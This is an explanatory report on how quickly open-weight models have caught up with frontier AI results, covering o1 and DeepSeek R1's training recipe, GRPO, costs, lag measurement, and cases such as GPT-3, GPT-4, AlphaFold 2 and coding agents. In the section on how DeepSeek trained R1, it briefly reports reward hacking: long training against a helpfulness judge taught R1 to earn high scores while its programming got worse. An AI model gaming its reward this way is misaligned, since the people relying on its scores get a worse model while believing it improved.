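# Will future frontier AI results be reproduced as quickly as reasoning models were?

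## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier result is a capability that the most advanced AI developers demonstrate before anyone else. Other developers usually match it later, and some release their models for anyone to download. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, which is a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model of similar ability, 130 days later. It is unclear whether other developers will reproduce later frontier results as quickly.

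The delay matters because, while it lasts, a few firms decide who may use the capability. They can monitor their customers, turn some away and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. None of this works once people have downloaded the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

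The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Restrictions on the largest training runs can therefore slow the race at the frontier, but they cannot keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, scarce for long. Toner would use the buffer to build defences, which can be more ambitious if it lasts two years rather than four months.

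A long delay also has drawbacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some of the benefits of downloadable models that people go without while they wait. Security teams can inspect such a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can train it further for their own use.

### How a model is made, and what a follower needs

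A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process of setting them. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is not yet good at doing what people ask.

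Post-training is everything that developers do to the base model afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. People can score the attempts, but a program can do it when the answer is checkable, for example by comparing the result of a sum with the known answer or running code against tests. An RL environment combines a task, a simulated workplace and an automatic scorer so that a model can practise the task. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug, the tools a programmer would use, and the tests that the repaired code must pass.

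Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 came out of this second stage. They write a step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, so each question takes more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean.

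Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used. For example, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in October 2026, is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Moonshot kept the base model and, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, added substantially more reinforcement learning, run jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. A developer that already has a good base model can evidently release a stronger model within a few months, without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

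A follower first needs compute, which is the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or money. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The follower also needs data. Since the shift to post-training, it needs environments too, which somebody has to build.

Know-how is harder to quantify. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from an open-source project, gives some idea of how much is involved. The team rewrote its RL software from scratch. It then trained a separate expert model for each domain and merged their weights, partly to avoid spending time on making RL stable across mixed domains. Moonshot reports having solved roughly that problem, but reading its launch post is not enough to learn how.

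Lastly, replication takes skilled people, though money can partly substitute for them. Ben Cottier estimated this trade-off in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and eight similar models. He thought that with about $2 million of compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a group could afford more failed attempts, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough. These are rough guesses about a much smaller model, but the trade-off is general.

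### Matching a capability and reproducing a recipe

People who say that a rival has "reproduced" a frontier result may mean one of two things. The first is a capability match, in which an open-weight model reaches the measured level of an earlier closed model by any method. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or chosen partners. The second is a recipe reproduction, in which outsiders rebuild the method behind a result and publish enough for others to repeat it.

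Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of a match. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. On the day Moonshot published its weights, K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. This result did not show anyone outside Anthropic how Fable 5.1 had been trained.

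The work that followed R1 is an example of recipe reproduction. DeepSeek published the weights and outlined its method, including the RL algorithm and the use of simple scoring rules, but withheld the training data and many of the settings. A version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives "xxx" as the address where the data will be released. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the groups that worked to fill the gaps.

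One of these projects, Light-R1, began with a million mathematics problems and discarded those that a small model solved easily. It had R1 write solutions to the remaining 76,000 or so, kept only the correct ones, and finished with a second round on about 3,000 especially hard problems. The team used this material to fine-tune a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The result scored 73.0 on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 72.6 for a model of the same size that DeepSeek made with R1's help. Light-R1 published its dataset, as did two similar projects, OpenThoughts and Open-R1. Light-R1 reproduced one of R1's small offshoots, using solutions that R1 itself wrote, which is much less than rebuilding R1.

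Most of the figures that circulated in 2026, including Raschka's and the four-month average from the research group Epoch AI, are about matches. Matches are easy to count because this takes only two scores and two dates. They are also the right thing to count when studying misuse, because an attacker has no use for the recipe. The recipe matters more for predicting who will be able to produce the next result.

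### Open weights and open source

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) strictly defines an open-weight model as one released with the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. These let a user run and alter the model, but they are not enough to repeat its training.

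Open source requires more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Under that definition, developers must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". They do not have to release the data themselves. One of the people InfoQ (2024) quoted on the definition stressed that developers need not make all the training data available.

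Few prominent models meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required account of its data. The exceptions come mostly from research institutes and public bodies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. The chip company Nvidia is an intermediate case, publishing a good part of the data behind its Nemotron models.

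*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the secrecy to GPT-3, when OpenAI and much of the industry began keeping both weights and training procedures to themselves. Companies that have since gone back to releasing weights still have reasons to withhold their data. The data are a trade secret, and because the law on copyright in training material remains unsettled, publishing a full list of sources could invite lawsuits. Releasing weights also brings a company users, whereas releasing a data recipe mostly helps its competitors.

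### Two ways to count the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it. On any given day, this definition gives two numbers, which can differ a lot.

Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on a test on 1 January, and a new one scores 70 on 1 July. An open-weight model that scores 50 also comes out on 1 July. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has today, which in this case is six months. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach the best closed model's score today. If the first open-weight model to score 70 comes out on 1 May of the next year, that lag is ten months. On 1 July, anyone can measure the backward-looking lag but can only forecast the forward-looking one.

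Governments need the forward-looking lag, because when they learn of a dangerous capability they want to know how long they have before an open-weight model reaches it. Published measurements are nearly always backward-looking, so they leave out every level that no open-weight model has reached yet, including perhaps those that will take longest. The two lags are equal for a completed pair such as o1-preview and R1, whose 130-day gap was the forward-looking lag in September 2024 and the backward-looking lag in January 2025.

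A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December 2026. Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but notes that laboratories may have reached the same score earlier in private. A withheld model is one that its developer has finished but keeps internal or gives only to selected users. It gives the developer a head start that is longer than the published lag.

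### How results spread

Cottier distinguished four ways that a model, or the means of making one, passes from one organisation to others. His list should also include distillation and theft.

- Open publication: the developer makes the model, data or code public, or allows someone else to. Meta did this with the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023.
- Replication: another group trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture and comes within 2% of the original's benchmark scores. Meta's OPT-175B was a deliberate replication of GPT-3.
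- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model. Most organisations that had a GPT-3-like model before May 2022 had got it this way.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea independently. Cottier doubted that this had played a significant part in his cases.
- Distillation: a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, as Light-R1 did with R1. Some researchers have managed with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it needs a teacher, distillation on its own cannot push the frontier forward.
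- Theft: someone takes weights or methods without permission, whether by hacking, by espionage or through a leak.

Cottier set leaks and espionage aside because neither seemed to have mattered so far. Soon afterwards, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, and Meta at first tried to have them taken down.

Replication in this sense is narrower than recipe reproduction because it requires the same architecture. It has also become hard to attempt with closed models, because a group cannot copy an architecture that the developer has not described. A group trying to match the closed models of 2026 will more likely combine incremental research with some distillation, and an outsider who sees only the finished weights may be unable to tell how much of each the group used.

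Observers suspect that four factors will slow the reproduction of future results. Training is getting more expensive. Developers keep their best RL environments private, along with what they learn from customers' use of their coding tools, an advantage that Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) singles out. They also hide their models' reasoning traces and publish less about their methods. Observers also suspect that three factors will speed reproduction up. A given amount of compute is getting cheaper, distillation lets a follower train its model on a stronger model's outputs, and several Chinese laboratories release the weights of their leading models.

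## How open models caught up with OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The post placed o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and among the top 500 American students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. At first, customers could use only "an early version", o1-preview, which ranked in the 62nd percentile on Codeforces according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. OpenAI's post gave rivals one valuable hint by attributing the results to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's step-by-step reasoning, but it included no algorithm, data or settings.

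The first models to follow o1 came out that November. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model on its chat site without releasing the weights, and Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a model with 32 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's tests, QwQ solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems. That probably beat o1-preview on this exam, since Zhang and colleagues report that another model beat o1-preview with a score of 43.1. QwQ was much weaker outside mathematics, scoring 41.9 on a set of programming problems where R1 later scored 65.9.

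OpenAI replaced the preview with the full o1 on 5 December and opened it to software developers on 17 December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its method. The same day, Moonshot described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, which it had trained with a different RL algorithm. Moonshot did not release the weights, so k1.5 does not count as an open-weight match, but it shows that a second Chinese company had matched o1 independently. DeepSeek released an improved version, R1-0528, on 28 May.

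### Four ways to time the same event

| Start | End | Time | What had happened by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | An open-weight model had reached o1-preview's level on a broad index |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days | An open-weight model had roughly equalled full o1 in mathematics and contest programming |
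| o1 for developers, 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 days | The same, counted from the version of o1 in DeepSeek's comparison |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 days | An open-weight model had closed the whole gap on a composite of harder tests |

The 130-day figure is R1's backward-looking lag at release, measured on the index Raschka used. It is the time since the release of o1-preview, the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high as R1. R1 therefore ranks no higher than o1-preview on this index, a more modest result than DeepSeek reported.

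*DeepSeek-R1* reports similar scores for R1 and the full o1 on the tasks that made o1 famous. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems against 79.2% for o1, and its Codeforces rating was 2029 against 2061. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. o1 kept a clear lead on other tests, scoring 47.0 against 30.1 on obscure facts, 75.7 against 71.5 on graduate-level science questions and 61.7 against 53.3 on code editing. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from official reports because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed.

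Outside tests gave mixed results. On 24 January, four days after its release, R1 tied with o1 and a Google model for first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested how well models could discover new elements by combining existing ones. R1 came near the human level but did worse than o1. It tried more unsuccessful new combinations than o1, but not more successful ones.

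Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give the longest figure in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They chose benchmarks that defined the period, including the AIME and a set of very difficult expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and ran most of the tests themselves. They rescaled each benchmark so that the best model of the period scored 100, and averaged the results. R1 started 12.1 points behind. R1-0528 scored 78 and closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview. This standard is stricter because a model that comes close doesn't count until it draws level. If the full o1 is the fairer target, the count starts in December and the time falls to a little under six months.

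These figures don't measure how long the work took. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch also repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1 was announced on 12 September, but it had already done some of the groundwork. It had published R1's RL algorithm earlier in 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and the data for R1's base model ran up to July of that year.

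### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it takes much less computing power to run than its size suggests. Its training data came from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denies adding any on purpose.

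DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL to the base model without showing it any worked examples. Each training step went as follows.

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning first and then stating a final answer.
2. A program scored every answer for correctness. It also checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
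3. The program compared each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question. If *r* is an answer's score, its advantage is *A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One safeguard limited how much a single step could change the model, and another penalised drift from a recent copy of it.

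Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions the model can solve some of the time, which is why a strong base model matters so much.

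DeepSeek calls the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will score, then compares the actual score with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the average score of the group of answers instead, which saves much memory and computing. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was convenience.

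R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its reasoning also grew longer, although nobody had given it examples of long reasoning. But the reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which it made by having R1-Zero solve problems and then cleaning up the correct solutions.
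2. It ran RL again with automatic scoring, and added a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a final round of RL on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests. For the general requests, other models trained to judge helpfulness and safety gave the scores.

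DeepSeek ordered the stages this way because a model that judges helpfulness is easier to fool than a program that checks sums. DeepSeek found that long training against such a judge taught R1 to earn high scores while its programming got worse, so it used these scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that the earlier stages had by then made R1's reasoning robust enough to withstand a less reliable reward.

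R1-Zero already had most of R1's reasoning ability. R1's four training stages raised the AIME math score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 24.7 to 87.6. A group that wanted only the mathematical ability could have stopped at R1-Zero, the simplest part of the training.

DeepSeek also described two methods that had failed. One was scoring each step of the reasoning separately, but it was hard to define a step or to judge automatically whether one was correct. The other was a tree search like the one used in the Go program AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Both methods were natural guesses about how o1 worked, so reporting the failures probably saved other groups some time.

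### What the training cost

DeepSeek says the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's data-centre processor made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 about 80 hours on the same machines, so the two runs would have taken about 12 days back to back.

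The base model, V3, cost far more than R1's additional training. The V3 paper, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), puts V3's full training at 2.788 million H800 hours, or nearly $5.6 million at the same rental rate. A company that already had V3 could add reasoning for about 5% of that cost. A company without a comparable base model would have had to pay to train one as well, or download one.

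Some observers doubted these numbers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) mentions that Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, believed DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips. Even if he was right, DeepSeek's figures could still be correct, because a company can own many chips and use a small share of them for one run. But the figures are a poor guide to DeepSeek's total spending. The $294,000, for instance, leaves out salaries and preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

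Epoch AI estimates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times as many as the 4 × 10²⁴ it estimates for R1, but this ratio is uncertain. The R1 estimate is easy to check. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, so with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, pretraining alone took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI has published no such numbers for o1. Epoch calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference depends on both assumptions being right.

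### Rebuilding the recipe

After DeepSeek released R1, other groups tried to reproduce its method in public. Some of the projects that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in May 2025 fine-tuned existing models on solutions written by R1, as Light-R1 did. Hugging Face's Open-R1, the largest project of this kind with R1 in its name, collected 220,000 mathematics problems and used R1 to write two to four solutions to each. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 55.5 for the model of that size that DeepSeek had derived from R1.

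Other projects repeated the RL itself, which better tests whether outsiders had understood the method. Several started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model DeepSeek had also used in a trial.

| Model | Starting point | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's trial at 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B base model | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun) | Qwen2.5-32B base model | 48.1 |
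| DAPO (ByteDance) | Qwen2.5-32B base model | 50.0 |
| VAPO (ByteDance) | Qwen2.5-32B base model | 60.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 (Skywork) | DeepSeek's 32-billion offshoot of R1 | 79.7 |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | 77.9 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | 79.8 |

Outsiders matched DeepSeek's result at this size within months and then beat it. Their methods and data differed considerably. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO, 129,000 problems and a reward for correct answers only. DAPO used a modified GRPO and 17,000 problems, which the team had rewritten so that every answer was a whole number and the checking program could hardly make a mistake. The team also dropped questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from these. Teams got good results both with and without a penalty for drifting from an earlier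 copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the competing algorithms differ little in theory.

Small versions were also cheap. DeepScaleR started from the smallest model DeepSeek derived from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, and raised its AIME score from 28.9 to 43.1, passing o1-preview. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the project's reported cost as 3,800 hours on A100 chips, or about $4,500. That covers training in a narrow skill and excludes what DeepSeek had already spent on the starting model.

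The RL projects in the survey trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so none repeated R1's training at close to its full size. The best result from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter base model, 60.4, is far below R1-Zero's 77.9. Skywork-OR1 matched R1 on this exam, but it started from a model that had already been trained on R1's solutions. The projects also concentrated on mathematics and code, and largely ignored the general-purpose examples that made R1 pleasant to use. Some scores may be too high because the training data included test questions. Of the fine-tuning datasets in the survey, only Light-R1 and one other came with a report of proper checks for this, and Light-R1 found questions from a popular mathematics benchmark in several public datasets.

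Part of the difficulty was that DeepSeek published its recipe in stages. A fuller, revised version of the paper came out in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. It gives the learning rates, batch sizes and number of steps, for which the first wave of projects had to find workable values by experiment. One of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*). Another, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

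In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, the nearest thing to a complete public recipe for a reasoning model, publishing its data and code along with its weights. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens, with some help from distillation. If Olmo 3 counts as reproducing the recipe, that took ten months from the release of R1 and fourteen from o1-preview, though its largest version has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's total.

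### A checklist for later results

Five conditions seem to have made this case fast. For any later frontier result, one can ask whether they hold.

- **Do followers have a strong enough base model?** DeepSeek's first RL attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on the AIME. The models repeated themselves instead of making use of the extra length. Gains came only at 32 billion parameters and above. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* notes that researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with much worse results, presumably because the base models were weaker. By late 2024, anyone could download V3 or Qwen2.5.
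- **Can a program check the work quickly and cheaply?** R1's gains were largest where it could. Between V3 and R1, which share a base model, the AIME score doubled from 39.2 to 79.8, while the score on repairing real software rose only from 42.0 to 49.2. DeepSeek explains that evaluating software tasks took so long that it did little RL on them.
- **Is the method simple and forgiving?** GRPO, PPO and Moonshot's algorithm all worked, with datasets of very different sizes. A method that works only with one exact combination of settings would take outsiders much longer to find.
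- **Do rivals know that it works, and roughly how?** OpenAI's announcement included both the scores and the general approach. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile: once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others are willing to put serious effort into it.
- **Has a follower published a working version?** R1's paper and weights made the projects of 2025 possible. They had no part in R1's own speed, so this condition matters for recipe reproduction and for later matches, but not for the first match.

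The evidence is best for the first two of these conditions, because DeepSeek's experiments varied the size of the base model and R1 improved more on some tasks than others. The role of OpenAI's announcement is harder to judge. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and was building the base model, so it might have built R1 without o1, though later.

R1 equalled o1 at repairing software, scoring 49.2 to o1's 48.9 despite little training for it, because o1 was not very good at it either. When R1 came out, the frontier results to match were in mathematics and contest programming, which are among the easiest kinds of work to check automatically. The same team with the same chips would have found it harder to catch up with a model whose main advance was in long software projects.

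The open-weight lag also depends on whether a fast follower is willing to release its weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek reported comparable work on the same day, but only DeepSeek let people download the model. If DeepSeek had also withheld its weights, the technical work would have gone just as quickly, but the lag would have been longer than 130 days.

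## How long other frontier results took: GPT-3, GPT-4, AlphaFold 2 and coding agents

OpenAI's o1 was unusually easy to reproduce. Rivals already had strong base models, programs could easily check the work, and a simple training method was enough. Rivals lacked some of these advantages when reproducing four other frontier results: OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and the coding agents of late 2025.

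### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training settings in a May 2020 paper but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on his case studies for Rethink Priorities. He used public documents and consulted around 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience building large language models. Many of his figures are estimates whose ranges span a factor of ten.

DeepMind was the first to catch up. It finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. It published nothing about Gopher for another year, and Cottier thinks this delay probably slowed other developers. He thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for such a model, but didn't know that it would be so useful or that larger models improve so predictably.

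Developers with fewer resources took much longer. Meta released its replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's threshold for "equally good". It also wasn't fully open-weight, because researchers had to apply for the weights. In November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the lag was more than 29 months.

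| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Better hardware accounts for much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run, since the chips Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI used. Meta's project took about 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 23 months had passed before the project began.

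Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle and expertise the second. He estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in the average project. Missing code and data mattered less. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed the group by two months and the lack of ready-made data by another month. Copying GPT-3's published settings saved it about a month. Meta, which had more engineers, lost only about two weeks to the missing code.

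The wait was also longer because developers were unwilling to release weights. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models that other organisations had built before OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. Several companies therefore had the capability well before the public could download such a model.

### GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives test scores but withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, in line with Cottier's forecast that leading developers would publish less. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

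The first convincing open-weight match for GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Time reported the same lag from a study by Epoch AI. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama scored 87.3% on MMLU. It also beat a newer version of GPT-4, from January 2024, in 14 of the 16 comparisons Meta published and tied in another. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a different benchmark, WeirdML, also finds that Llama took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

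HumanEval would give an earlier date. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored 75.6% in Meta's tests, well above GPT-4's original 67.0%. Even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.6%. Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. MMLU is the better guide here because it covers far more than short programming problems.

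Meta doesn't seem to have needed a secret technique. It used a standard architecture and chose simple post-training methods because they were more stable. It credits the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and greater scale. It chose the model's size by extrapolating from small training runs, a method other researchers had already published.

The difficulty was the size of the main run. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model, on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a speed of about 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which gives

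3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds,

or 67 days without a break. In practice there were many breaks, and Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. The training data ran to the end of 2023, so Meta was still collecting material nine months after GPT-4 came out. OpenAI's own bill had been large too: Fortune (2024) gives the cost of training GPT-4 as more than $100 million.

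OpenAI's actual head start was longer than 16 months. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, which puts Llama 3.1 nearly two years behind.

o1 took less time to match than GPT-4 because developers didn't have to pretrain a new base model. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it already had, whereas Meta needed a new and far larger one to match GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

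### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had long tried to predict the shape from the sequence. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every other entry at CASP14, a competition in which teams predict structures that are not yet public. DeepMind outlined its approach in a conference talk but didn't publish the details at the time.

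David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second, set out to rebuild the method from that outline. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas the team took from the talk, including refining the positions of the atoms directly and training the whole network at once, from the input sequence to the final structure. The talk didn't cover how to connect the parts, so the team tried many arrangements. Its best network processed the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional structure in parallel, passing information among all three.

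The result, RoseTTAFold, had entered a continuous blind test by 15 May 2021 and beat the other public prediction servers over the following month. The team posted its paper in June, according to GeekWire, and published it in *Science* on 15 July, about seven months after the competition and on the same day DeepMind's full method appeared.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 without matching it. Its average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure resembles the real one, was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. Epoch estimates that AlphaFold 2 used about twice as much training compute, a much smaller gap than the fiftyfold one Meta had to close. Baek and colleagues suspect that hardware partly explains the difference in accuracy. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained on fragments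 totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after an initial database search.

Reproducing the full recipe took longer, even with DeepMind's paper to work from. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind did not release the training code or the training data. The open-source project OpenFold rewrote the code. *OpenProteinSet* reports that a model trained with it averaged 73.8 on 90 test structures from the next CASP competition, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, well within the margin of error. But the OpenFold team lacked the resources to repeat every stage, so it used DeepMind's weights to generate part of the training data.

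### Coding agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. Cloutier and colleagues date the start of useful agents to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They combined four benchmarks of software engineering, web research and other office work into one score. On that score, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

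The obstacle is harder to identify for coding agents than in the earlier cases. By then, followers had large base models and R1's published training method. But that method works best when a program can check answers quickly, and agents' tasks are long and slow to check. The most likely bottleneck was therefore the supply of realistic practice tasks with reliable scoring. Another was probably the harness, the software that gives a model access to files and tools. Cloutier and colleagues attribute much of Anthropic's success to its work on the model and the harness together.

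### Does catch-up time halve with each era?

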